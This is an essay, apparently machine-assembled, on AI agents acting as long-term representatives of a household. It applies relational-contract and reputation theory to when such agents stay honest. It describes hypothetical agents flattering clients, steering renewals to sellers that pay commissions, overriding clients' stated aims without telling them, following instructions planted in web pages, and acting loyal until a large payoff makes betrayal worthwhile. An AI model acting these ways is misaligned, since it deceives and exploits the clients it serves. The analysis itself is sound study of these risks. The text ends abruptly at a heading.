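# AI agents as long-term representatives of clients: how trust is earned and abused

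## What a long-term AI representative is, and why clients must trust it

An AI agent is software that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. A long-term AI representative is one that does this for the same person or organisation over months or years. It buys, books, negotiates and advises, and it keeps a record of past dealings, which it draws on in later ones. Consumers can already sign up for such agents. One is Meta's Muse, which the company says books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

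An AI agent chooses the steps toward a goal its user sets, whereas older software leaves that choice to the user. A spreadsheet, for example, recalculates when someone changes a cell. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a flight that lands before their daughter's recital. The agent picks the flight and moves the user's dentist appointment if it conflicts with the flight.

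A client is the person or organisation an agent acts for, which economists and lawyers call the "principal". A representative is a human or AI agent that acts for a client over many dealings, with some discretion. A provider is the company that builds or operates an AI agent and earns money from it.

### A household and its agent

An imaginary household of two parents and a teenager lives in a house near a river and uses an AI agent for five years to handle its insurance, travel and bills. The family found the agent through their bank, which offers it under its own name, though a separate provider built and runs it. The parents have authorised the agent to pay regular bills, switch energy and phone suppliers, renew or replace the home and car policies each year, and spend up to $2,000 on a trip without asking. Over the five years, it handles sixty rounds of bills, ten insurance renewals and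 perhaps a dozen trips.

No set of instructions covers every decision the agent must make. "Keep us properly insured" leaves the agent to choose the insurer, the exclusions and the excess (the part of a loss that the household bears itself). Human agents face the same problem, and the law gives them implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a client who wants a document to arrive by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has had problems lately has probably acted within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may owe the client the extra $50.

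By the fifth year, the agent's records include the father's heart condition, which a travel insurer asked about, the weeks when the house is empty, the prices the parents have accepted without complaint, and the style of message that gets quick approval. A good representative needs most of this information, but the same records would also show how far a bill could rise before anyone in the house objected.

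How much the household can check depends on what the agent is buying. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes ordinary goods such as petrol, whose qualities everyone knows, from search goods such as clothes, which buyers inspect first, and experience goods such as wine, which buyers can judge once they have drunk it. Electricity is an ordinary good, and a hotel room is an experience good because a guest can judge it after one night. Home insurance is close to a credence good, a service whose quality or necessity the client cannot judge even after receiving it.

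*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses car repair to explain three abuses that credence goods allow. Undertreatment means giving less than the client needs, as when a mechanic adjusts an engine that needs a new part. Overtreatment means giving more than the client needs, such as a new engine when an adjustment would do. Overcharging means billing for more than was given. A dishonest garage's choice among them depends on what the customer can see. If the customer pays only when the car runs but cannot observe the repair, the garage will do the small job and bill for the large one. If the customer asks to keep the replaced parts, overcharging becomes difficult, and the garage is tempted to make unnecessary repairs instead.

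The household's agent could do the same things with insurance. It could buy travel cover that duplicates a policy the family already holds, or charge for a search of forty insurers after searching four. Undertreatment is harder to detect here than at the garage, because a badly repaired car soon breaks down again, while a family may not notice that its home policy lacks flood cover until there is a flood. If there is no flood for five years, the agent's service could seem good for all that time even though the cover was bad.

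### From a single task to a continuing mandate

If the parents had asked for only one flight, they could have compared the fare themselves, and the relationship would have ended once the ticket was bought. A continuing mandate stays in force until the client withdraws it. When a renewal falls due, the agent starts work without a new request, and how one task turns out affects how closely the parents check the next. A mandate's duration is separate from its breadth. Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* draws the textbook distinction between a special agent, such as an estate broker who may find a buyer but may not sign the sale, and the holder of a general power of attorney, such as a relative who looks after a hospital patient's affairs. The household's agent has a fairly narrow remit that lasts a long time.

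A long relationship also gives the provider something to lose. Continuation value is what a party expects to gain from the rest of the relationship, in today's terms. It is calculated with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that converts next period's gain into today's terms and accounts for the chance that the relationship ends. Suppose the provider clears $10 a month from the household, with no fixed end date. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, next month's $10 counts as $9.90 today, the following month's counts as about $9.80, and all future months add up to 10 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or $990. If the household is quite likely to leave, so that the factor drops to 0.90, the total falls to $90.

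A relationship with enough continuation value can support a relational contract, which is an understanding that both sides keep because they value future dealings, not because a court enforces it. For example, the provider might refuse commissions from insurers even though its terms of service don't forbid them, and the household might stay with the provider without shopping around each spring.

### Trust and mere reliance

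People rely on many things they do not trust, such as a chair or the weather, to use the examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. One influential answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits to Annette Baier, is that only trust can be betrayed. When someone merely relies on something, such as an alarm clock, and it fails, they are only disappointed. Past some point, monitoring and constraining someone more also means trusting them less.

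*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the boss's reaction but won't trust the boss with bad news.

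Their definition covers only parties that the truster sees as acting with a will of their own, and whether software qualifies is an open question. The relational trust that matters for the household doesn't depend on the answer. It is a client's willingness, built on shared history, to rely on a representative without checking each act. The parents can trust an agent in this way even if software cannot betray anyone, and the people at the company behind the agent could still betray them.

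The household needs this trust, since an agent would save the parents little work if they had to check everything it did. Such trust also seems to grow with use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by Anthropic of people using its coding agent, Claude Code. The study found that new users approve all of the agent's actions in advance in about 20 percent of sessions, and that more experienced users grant more autonomy. Some of the increase in autonomy may reflect a better product and more ambitious tasks.

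*Ecologies of Public Trust*, a study of the British health service's contact-tracing app, distinguishes trust based on previous experience from trust based on the other side's interest in honouring it. The parents' growing trust is mostly the first kind. It comes from things they can see, such as bills paid on time and decent hotels, but they extend it to the insurance, where they cannot judge whether it is deserved.

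The philosopher Russell Hardin instead bases trust on interest. In his view, a trustworthy party wants the relationship to last and therefore treats the other side's interests as part of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves the interests he must serve to keep them, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Much the same problem applies to the provider. Wanting to keep the household's subscription gives it a reason to look after the interests the household can observe, but a much weaker reason to look after the rest.

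### Loyalty, and the parties behind the agent

The law addresses this problem through fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for another's benefit. Its core is loyalty, which forbids undisclosed conflicts of interest and secret profits. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party through its position, and from using the client's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. The client can consent to such conduct, but only after the agent has dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the client's judgement. These rules target self-dealing, which means using a client's authority, money or information to benefit the representative or its provider. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with $10,000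 to buy a hundred widgets finds them for $9,000, bills the client $10,000 and keeps the difference.

These rules assume one client and one agent, but Cheong and colleagues point out that several parties steer an AI agent at once. Most AI agents are also not legal agents, which is partly why writers such as Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, propose fiduciary standards for them.

In the household's case, the client is the family. The model is the trained neural network that reads the family's records and produces each decision. The provider trains or licenses the model, connects it to tools and earns the fee. The bank is a deploying firm, which offers the agent to its customers and can add standing instructions (a "system prompt") that the family never sees. The sellers are insurers, airlines and energy companies, some of whom would pay the provider or the bank for a recommendation.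 A seller may not need to pay, because the agent reads web pages and emails as part of its work, and outsiders can plant instructions in them.

A human broker who picks a policy also stands to gain the commission, but when an AI model picks it, the provider gains or loses the money. Models have no assets or reputation at stake, as Cheong and colleagues observe, so the prospect of losing a client can influence a model's conduct only through how the provider and the deploying firm train it, what they instruct it to do and which options they let it see. A provider with every reason to be honest may still ship a model that flatters, and a model may decline an instruction to favour a paying seller. Evidence about a company's incentives is therefore not, by itself, evidence about its model's behaviour, or vice versa.

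### Four ways to fail the client

Suppose that in the third year the agent renews the home policy for $1,400 when another insurer offered the same cover for $1,250. The parents see a renewal notice and a payment. At least four failures could explain the overpayment.

The agent may have rejected the cheaper policy because it misread the exclusions, which would be an honest error. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. This was hardly what its user wanted, but no one with a conflict of interest profited from it. Fiduciary duty tolerates a good deal of honest error, and Erickson notes that few people expect perfection even from a child's guardian.

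An agent may also be sycophantic, telling clients what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When the mother once remarked that she had always liked their insurer, the agent praised the choice and left out the cheaper quote. Training can produce this habit unintentionally. Developers commonly adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and if the raters enjoy agreement, the model will learn to agree. The provider may still profit, since, as Erickson argues, telling users that they are mistaken could reduce their engagement and satisfaction in the short run. A provider that noticed this and tuned its agent to flatter clients would also be self-dealing.

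An agent can put its provider's interests ahead of the client's without using flattery, for example by steering a renewal toward an insurer that pays the provider a commission. Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent passes over an offer at $425 and buys the item for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with the more expensive seller. The shopper has no cause for suspicion because the purchase is within budget.

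Lastly, the model may have put its own judgement in place of the client's. It read both policies correctly and nobody paid to influence it, but, without telling the parents, it gave weight to the more expensive insurer's financial strength, which they had never asked it to consider. Unlike an honest error, which gets the facts wrong while pursuing the client's aim, this changes the aim. A human agent's duty to follow lawful instructions is meant to stop the agent from doing this. The worry already puts some people off the products on sale. Hed Kovetz, for example, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by CBS News for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), feared among other things that such agents might go beyond users' instructions.

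A single renewal cannot show which of these happened, but many renewals might. Honest errors should scatter, sometimes favouring the more expensive insurer and sometimes the cheaper one. Self-dealing favours whoever pays, sycophancy favours whatever the client has already said, and a model's misplaced judgement skews its choices the same way for client after client, regardless of payment. But the household sees only ten renewals in five years and rarely sees the quotes the agent turned down. The provider has records of many households, so it is far better placed to find the pattern, though it may have a reason not to look.

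### What the evidence has to settle

The question is whether a continuing relationship makes an AI representative more honest, because the provider wants to keep the client's business, or rewards flattery and hidden self-dealing, because the client checks less and the agent's records contain more information.

Economic theory can show when future business outweighs a secret gain, but it cannot establish that any actual provider meets those conditions. Studies of doctors, mechanics and financial advisers show how they treat returning clients, and the history of professional safeguards shows which rules changed their conduct. Both concern people with incomes and licences to lose, so they apply more directly to providers than to models. Simulations and tests can vary one thing at a time, such as a seller's payment or the amount the agent has stored about its client. They are the best way to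 tell the four failures apart, but a test that lasts an afternoon is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over five years. Products in use show what companies sell and how they earn from it, but usually not what a loyal agent would have bought instead. Proposed duties and designs show what lawmakers and engineers could demand of a provider, but most have no track record yet.

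## Theory: when the prospect of future business keeps a representative honest

Business partners often keep promises that no court would enforce. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, many of whom paid little attention to contract law. One purchasing agent explained, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." Buyers and sellers sent each other forms with their own terms printed on the back. Ten of the twelve purchasing agents said the two sets of terms frequently conflicted, and most of them went ahead with the order anyway. A packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its 1953 orders and found that 75 percent lacked either agreed terms or a binding contract.

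Macaulay thought that other sanctions served the same purpose as the law. Sellers wanted repeat orders, some buyers graded their suppliers on report cards, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. But he noted that buyers could test most of the products to check that they matched the order. The household cannot test its flood cover the way a factory can measure a machine part on the day it arrives. The study was preliminary, and Macaulay warned that his sample, which leaned towards machinery makers, could be biased.

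The legal scholar Ian Macneil turned this kind of observation into a theory of contract. As Gudel describes it in a chapter on teaching contract law, Macneil started with a continuum from discrete contracts to relational ones. A discrete contract is short, usually has two parties, covers a simple exchange for money and involves so little personal contact that either side could hand its part to someone else. Booking one flight is close to the discrete end. The household's five-year mandate is much nearer the relational end, although, oddly, the provider can replace the model that does the work without the family noticing.

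Economists came to this subject through the theory of repeated games. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) credits work from 1980 and 1981 with showing that prices above the competitive level can give a firm a reason to maintain quality, because it earns the extra profit only if buyers come back. *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (MacLeod and Malcomson, 1989) examines which agreements between a firm and a worker can survive when a court cannot verify how well the worker performs. It finds that an informal agreement can hold only if the two jointly gain enough more from staying together than from parting, and that if they do, some agreement will hold however they divide the gain. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) extends the analysis to hidden costs and hidden effort, and shows that the best agreement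 can often repeat the same simple terms every period.

### The self-enforcement condition

Suppose the provider earns an honest profit of v a month from the household. In any month it can also cheat, for instance by taking a secret commission on a renewal, and gain g on top of v. The household notices the cheating with probability q, and if it notices, it leaves for good. The monthly discount factor, d, also accounts for the chance that the household leaves for an unrelated reason.

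If the provider stays honest, it earns v this month and keeps the continuation value, d·v/(1−d), so honesty is worth

v + d·v/(1−d).

If the provider cheats this month and behaves afterwards, it collects v + g now, but it keeps the future profits only if the household fails to notice, which has probability 1−q. Cheating is therefore worth

v + g + (1−q)·d·v/(1−d).

Honesty is at least as profitable when the first sum is no smaller than the second. The v cancels, and so does most of the future profit, which leaves

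g ≤ q·d·v/(1−d).

The right-hand side is the continuation value multiplied by the chance of losing it. The same limit applies if the provider plans to cheat every month rather than once, as long as each month brings a new chance q of discovery, because the provider faces the same choice each month.

With v = $10 and d = 0.98, the continuation value is 10 × 0.98/0.02, or $490. If the household always detects cheating, no secret gain below $490 is worth taking. If it detects cheating one time in twenty, the limit drops to $24.50. In the third year, the household overpaid by $150 on its home policy. If the insurer passed a sixth of that, or $25, to the provider, the payment would exceed the $24.50 limit.

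Malcomson's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2010) derives a more general version in which the client may also promise a bonus for good work. The client's gain from the relationship then also helps keep the provider honest, because a client with a lot to lose can credibly promise to pay. If the service were worth $15 a month more to the household than it costs, the joint gain would be $25 a month, and the limit under perfect detection would rise from $490 to $1,225. Because both sides' gains count, how they are divided doesn't matter in MacLeod and Malcomson's result. A flat subscription has no bonus, so only the provider's $10 gain counts.

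Some evidence suggests that real traders reach this limit. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, describe their study of Kenyan rose exporters, who promise flowers to foreign buyers under agreements that courts could hardly enforce. An exporter can always break its promise and sell at the Dutch flower auction, so the auction price indicates how strong the temptation is to do so. The price peaks around Valentine's Day, when roses cost about 40 percent more than in an average week. The data for that week are consistent with a 1 percent rise in the auction price cutting the quantity traded within a relationship by 1 percent. Partners would behave this way if they were already trading as much as the relationship could support. The estimated value of an average relationship was a little under four weeks' turnover.

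Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee honesty. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however valuable cooperation would have been. Macchiavello and Morjaria note that people in laboratory games cooperate more often when the condition holds, but much less than the theory suggests. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as cheating. The parents may assume that their agent takes no commissions while the provider regards commissions as normal business, and even a large continuation value won't resolve that misunderstanding.

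### What lowers the limit

The condition fails most simply when v is zero. Malcomson stresses that future business disciplines a supplier only if the supplier expects a strictly positive profit from it. If competition among agents drives the subscription price down to cost, the provider loses no profit when a client leaves, whatever the values of q and d. An agent that is free to the household is a harder case, because its provider must earn money somewhere. If that money comes from sellers' secret payments, the provider will still want to keep the client, but this gives it a reason to keep the client ignorant.

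Known end dates also weaken the incentive. Suppose the family is emigrating and will cancel after twelve more monthly payments. The provider may well know this, since its agent is booking the removal van. The profit still to come is about $105 instead of $490, and with a one-in-twenty chance of detection the limit is only $5.27. In the last month the limit is zero. A family that foresaw this would cancel a month early, but that would make the previous month the last one, and repeating this reasoning could rule out the agreement from the start. MacLeod and Malcomson avoid the problem by assuming that the firm and the worker live forever. They add that honesty can survive finite working lives if each generation of workers learns enough about how the firm treated the previous one. A departing client who talks to other clients could have a similar effect.

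A provider that loses a client loses only the difference between what it earned from that client and its outside option, meaning what it would earn if the relationship ended. A human broker with a waiting list can replace a lost client within days. If the freed hours earn the broker $8 a month elsewhere, losing a client worth $10 a month costs only $2 a month, and the limit under perfect detection falls from $490 to $98. A software provider has a stronger reason to stay honest because it can usually serve one more household without dropping another. Losing a client therefore frees little of value, and the provider bears nearly all of the loss.

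Clients often can't see how good the other side's alternatives to the relationship are. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies an employer that knows its own alternatives when its worker does not. When the employer sets the terms, one with attractive alternatives wants to appear committed. It can promise large bonuses, get the extra effort and then refuse to pay. Her examples of broken promises include First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut year-end bonuses. Halac finds very similar results when the agent has the private information. A provider quietly preparing to sell its consumer business could likewise keep advertising a lifelong relationship.

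Switching costs have two opposite effects on the provider's incentive to stay honest. Macaulay mentioned the expense and delay of leaving a familiar supplier, and for the household these would include teaching a new agent five years of preferences. The $24.50 limit holds if every client who notices cheating leaves. If only half leave, it falls to $12.25. But clients who find it hard to leave also leave less often for other reasons, which raises d. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the continuation value, from $490 to $990. With these numbers, switching costs make the provider more honest only if at least about half of the clients who catch it cheating still leave.

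Performance is also often a matter of opinion. When only the client can judge the work, a promised bonus is unreliable because the client can save money by calling good work bad. Levin shows that the best agreement then pays one of two amounts and ends the relationship after poor performance. The client also loses from ending it, which removes the temptation to call good work bad. The drawback is that bad luck can end a relationship in which both sides were honest.

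The same drawback affects a household that can only guess. Suppose it leaves whenever a month's dealings look suspicious, and this happens in 5 percent of the months when the agent cheats and 2 percent of those when it doesn't. Cheating then raises the chance of dismissal by three percentage points instead of five. An honest provider also expects a shorter relationship, so it has less to protect. The limit becomes

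g ≤ (0.05 − 0.02) × 0.98 × 10/(1 − 0.98 × 0.98),

or about $7.42, less than a third of the earlier $24.50. If suspicion is equally likely either way, as it may be with a credence good, the limit is zero.

### Who has something to lose when the representative is an AI

The derivation assumed that whoever decides to cheat also loses the $10 a month. This is true of a self-employed broker, but with an AI agent, the model decides whether to cheat, while the provider would lose the value of future business. The provider may also replace the model with a newer one regardless of how well the model has served the client.

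*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that legal liability cannot deter a model, because it works by threatening things that human agents care about and models do not, such as future income, personal relationships and freedom. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents dealing with one another may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs, because people can start and end them at will. Their promises can therefore be "cheap talk".

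The argument is right about the model, but it removes less than it may seem to, because the model receives neither v nor g. Without a share of the commission, it has no financial motive to cheat that a threat would need to outweigh. It may still cheat or flatter because of its training, its instructions or the material it reads, and the remedy has to be applied there.

Even if an AI agent has no reputation to protect, its provider can have good reason to keep it honest, just as a vending machine's owner has good reason to stop the machine from taking coins without delivering anything. A provider that values the household's subscription can train its model to ignore sellers' payments, and can check the renewals the model chooses.

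I think the reply succeeds in principle, but it needs a provider that can tell when its model is failing clients and fix the problem.

A company that never checks which insurers its agent favours cannot act on its incentive to correct that favouritism. Training may also fail to remove the favouritism, or may remove it only in the situations the company tested.

Several companies may also share the continuation value. Suppose the household's $10 splits into $7 for the provider and $3 for the bank. With detection at one in twenty, the two together should refuse any secret gain below $24.50, but the bank alone should refuse only gains below $7.35. If the bank writes the standing instructions and keeps the commission, a $10 payment from an insurer is enough to tempt it. The bank's limit would be higher if an angry household might also move its mortgage.

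Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, goes further than the reply and tries to build the incentive into the agent itself. In Su's model, designers can choose an agent's discount factor. An agent's present conduct can affect its future if it keeps its identity and memory, while an agent that faces replacement has a discount factor of zero. The designers would then tie computing power, memory and permissions to the agent's verified record. Su claims only that these allocations could affect an agent's decisions much as pay and authority affect an employee's, not that agents have feelings or needs.

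The experiment supports only part of this. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 checkable tasks, prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated more resources to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. But more computing power can improve an agent's work without motivating it, and the experiment measured success at tasks, not honesty towards a client. The result gives a provider little reason to expect that telling its model about future business will make the model loyal.

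Even when the provider has the incentive to keep its agent honest, clients must be able to link the agent's past conduct to the provider. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat, abandon its damaged reputation and start again under a new identity. The easier it is to start again, the less the agent's reputation restrains it. A good reputation also brings in more business, which increases both what the agent could lose by cheating and what it could gain. The problem is most serious in anonymous online markets, though a known company could also retire a discredited agent and launch it under another name.

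One remedy Gatta and colleagues consider is a stake, a sum the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. If the household's provider staked $500 and the household had a one-in-twenty chance of catching it cheating, the stake would raise the $24.50 limit by $25. But the stake ties up money even while the provider is honest, and someone has to establish that the provider cheated before the provider forfeits it.

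### One model, many clients

A provider rarely has only one client. Suppose it takes the same secret commission from 1,000 households, each of which independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing. The chance that none of them notices is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is about 63 percent.

Whether this deters the provider depends on whether discoveries become public. If each household that notices leaves quietly, the provider expects to lose one client, worth $490, in exchange for 1,000 commissions, so any commission above 49 cents per household is profitable. If the first discovery becomes public and all 1,000 households leave, the provider expects to lose 63 percent of $490,000, and the break-even commission rises to about $310 per household. If only one discovery in a hundred becomes public, the break-even commission is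 a little over $5.

With full publicity, a larger client base makes uniform cheating riskier. The limit would be about $47 per household for a provider with 100 clients and almost the full $490 for one with 10,000. Each discovery is also more informative when clients share a model. Clients learn little about their own broker when another human broker is found taking bribes, but if one client shows that a model favours an insurer that pays for it, everyone whose renewals that model handled has reason to check them.

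The 63 percent figure assumes that the households notice the commission independently. If they all rely on the same price-comparison site, and that site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the commission to everyone, the chance that any household discovers it is 0.1 percent. A provider could also use its records to cheat only the households that never question a renewal, which would make detection even less likely.

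Discoveries may also stay private for legal reasons. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that providers can use their terms of service to require arbitration, bar class actions and cap their liability. Macaulay's purchasing agents could compare suppliers at trade meetings, but the parents have no such chance to compare renewals with the provider's other clients. As a result, they could discover the commission, cancel their subscription and never learn that 999 other households had paid it.

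## Theory: when repetition rewards flattery or later betrayal

The calculations so far assumed that every provider cheats whenever cheating is profitable. In reality, some providers would refuse a secret commission of any size, while others would take one as soon as it was worth the risk. The parents can't tell them apart by asking, so they have to judge by conduct. A provider that knows this will choose its conduct partly to look loyal, and conduct that looks loyal doesn't always serve the client.

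### Honest until the stakes rise

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the client goes wrong. Even an enemy has reason to give accurate advice for a while, because only a record of accurate advice makes an adviser credible, and credibility is most useful when a lot depends on the next decision. Sobel sees this as partly good news, since it explains how long arrangements can work without binding contracts. But at some point an enemy can gain more by using that credibility to deceive the client than by preserving it.

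Suppose sellers would pay the household's provider $20 a year in secret commissions on small purchases for four years. In the fifth year the parents need a new heating system, and an installer will pay the provider $900 to recommend it. Loyal advice on the heating would leave the parents $1,000 better off than choosing for themselves, and bought advice would leave them $1,000 worse off, so they should follow the agent only if they think the provider is at least 50 percent likely to be loyal. They start at 60 percent. They notice any cheating and ignore the agent for good afterward.

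A disloyal provider that takes the first $20 commission forfeits the $900 one, so it turns down all four small commissions, which costs it $80, and then takes the large one. A loyal provider turns down the small ones too. Because both kinds behave identically for four years, the parents learn nothing from the clean record and reach the fifth year still 60 percent sure that the provider is loyal. They are right to follow its advice, which is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000, or $200, on average, but four clean years are not proof of loyalty and don't justify skipping a rival quote for the heating.

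The self-enforcement condition supports the same warning. Future business worth $490 outweighs a $20 commission but not a $900 one, so the condition has to hold for the largest temptation the agent will face.

A clean record does carry some information when the client starts out more suspicious. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) consider a board that fills a post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An abler one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board sees a one-in-three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term, it would pick the safe candidate. With five terms to fill, it picks the abler one for the first four. If he doesn't share the board's aims, he hides this for three terms, has a one-in-two chance of hiding it in the fourth, and would follow his own aims in the fifth.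 A clean fourth term raises the board's estimate of the chance that he shares its aims from one third to one half, because half of the disloyal candidates would have revealed themselves in that term.

Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board benefits from this. It gets at least three terms of good work from a man it would never have hired if it had known his views. A client can also gain from a disloyal representative who is still building a reputation, provided the final betrayal is not too harmful.

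In both examples, the client recognises a betrayal when it happens. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is sometimes wrong. Because bad advice might be an honest mistake, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without their ever being certain of it. With most insurance advice, clients likewise can't be certain whether a bad recommendation was dishonest or mistaken.

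### Right advice that looks self-serving

Concern for reputation can also make an honest expert behave badly. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models a market in which the expert's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. Wolitzky (2024) sets out their example of a car mechanic in *Lecture 10* of an MIT course on game theory. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability. An honest mechanic has the same interests as his customers, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once and can see all past repairs, but not what the cars needed.

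Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer, the wrong one costs her $150, and 1 percent of mechanics are bad. A bad mechanic is right half the time by luck, so visiting him loses $25 on average, and customers will come as long as they think the chance that a mechanic is bad is below 80 percent. Each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad, since a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so half the time. Eight engines in a row raise the probability from 1 percent to 72 percent. A ninth raises it to 84 percent, which is above the 80 percent threshold, so customers stop coming.

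An honest mechanic who has just replaced eight engines will therefore do a tune-up on the next car even if it needs a new engine, at least if his discount factor is above about 0.71. The ninth customer can work this out, and she stays away because a mechanic who always does a tune-up is wrong half the time. Replacing the eighth engine would then end the business, so a mechanic who has replaced seven has the same reason to refuse, and the argument repeats back to the first customer. The possibility of eight cars in a row needing new engines is enough to close the garage, even though an honest mechanic would meet such a run only once in 256 times.

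That result assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself honest. Without this assumption, they may hire him occasionally, but what an honest mechanic can earn still shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient, even though patience made honesty easier to sustain in the earlier calculations.

The household's agent could face a mild version of this. A house near a river may need the most expensive flood policy, but recommending it looks like upselling, and an agent that has already recommended two expensive policies might leave it out. Unlike the motorists, the parents keep using the same agent, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. But *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* considers an agent that, much like a provider that depends on subscriptions, wants its client to keep using it for as long as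 possible, whether or not the agent is any good. It finds that reputational incentives can still be far too strong.

In *When is Reputation Bad?* (2008), Ely, Fudenberg and Levine find that the collapse occurs only if clients are free to stay away and everything the expert could do to attract them carries some risk of looking like the work of a bad expert. Letting clients see how the repairs turned out doesn't remove the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate.

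An adviser may give dishonest advice even when it is in no danger of losing the client. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who has exactly the same aims as the decision maker and cares about her reputation only because she wants him to believe her next time. In Morris's example, a social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she said so, a policy maker would be more inclined to think she was racist and to discount her later advice, so she may recommend the policy against her own judgement.

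In the household's case, suppose the parents think their agent is 80 percent likely to be unbiased, and that a biased agent would always recommend insurer A, which pays commissions. An unbiased agent identifies the better of A and B 75 percent of the time. If the agent recommends A and A turns out better, the parents' estimate still falls, from 80 to 75 percent. If A turns out worse, it falls to 50 percent. If the agent recommends B, they conclude it is unbiased, even if B turns out worse.

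Morris shows that when later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the client learns nothing from the advice. The honest adviser avoids the suspicious recommendation, and the biased one loses her reason to make it. This total loss of information is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so it falls where it does the least harm. In the model, concern for reputation also leads a biased adviser to give less biased advice and helps the client find out which kind of adviser he has. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm.

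This result depends heavily on the parents suspecting a bias in one known direction. If they thought the agent equally likely to favour A or B, it could still give honest advice in the simplest version of the model. A provider that takes commissions from one well-known insurer puts its agent in the worst position, because even sincere praise of that insurer looks paid for.

In one of Morris's numerical examples, a biased adviser lies most of the time when her reputation is very bad or very good, because a single report will hardly change it, and lies less often when it is in between. After five good years, the household's agent may have a reputation so good that one bad recommendation would hardly damage it.

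Clients can't be sure an agent is honest just because it is willing to make unpopular recommendations. Chen and Ishida (2014) argue that unbiased experts also sometimes take a blunt stance for the sake of their reputations.

### Why agreement pays

Clients also worry about whether an adviser is competent, which gives the adviser a reason to flatter them. Suppose the mother is 80 percent sure that the family's present insurer is the better of two. She thinks her agent is equally likely to be skilled, picking the better insurer 90 percent of the time, or useless, picking it half the time. Her estimate that the agent is skilled rises from 50 to 60 percent if it advises staying and drops to 34 percent if it advises switching.

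This can happen even if the client isn't vain. Her belief is probably right, and a skilled agent would probably share it, so she is correct to treat agreement as a sign of skill. Wolitzky traces the idea back at least to Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 work on financial advisers who want to look smart. If everyone expects asset A to be the better buy, an adviser whose own information favours B will not always say so.

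*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies the same reasoning to news outlets. Readers who cannot check a story judge the outlet partly by whether the story fits what they already believe, so an outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy slants its reports towards those beliefs. The slant shrinks when readers are likely to learn the truth later. In the mother's case, suppose the agent is skilled and starts from the same view as she does, but its evidence favours switching. If she takes its advice at face value, recommending the switch improves its standing with her only if she has at least a 58 percent chance of later learning which insurer was better. For a flood policy that the family may never claim on, the chance is probably much lower.

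Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) finds a similar problem inside firms. A manager who can't verify a worker's findings compares them with her own. Paying the worker for a match gives him a reason to investigate, but also to report whatever he thinks the manager believes. The firm therefore has to trade effort against candour, because a flat wage would remove the motive to flatter but also much of the motive to work.

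The household pays a flat subscription but can cancel it, and a provider that fears cancellation is in roughly the position of a worker whose bonus depends on agreeing with the manager. To flatter well, the worker has to guess the manager's opinion. The household's agent can guess the household's opinions from five years of messages, so this kind of flattery should get easier the longer the relationship lasts.

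### Testing an expert by refusing

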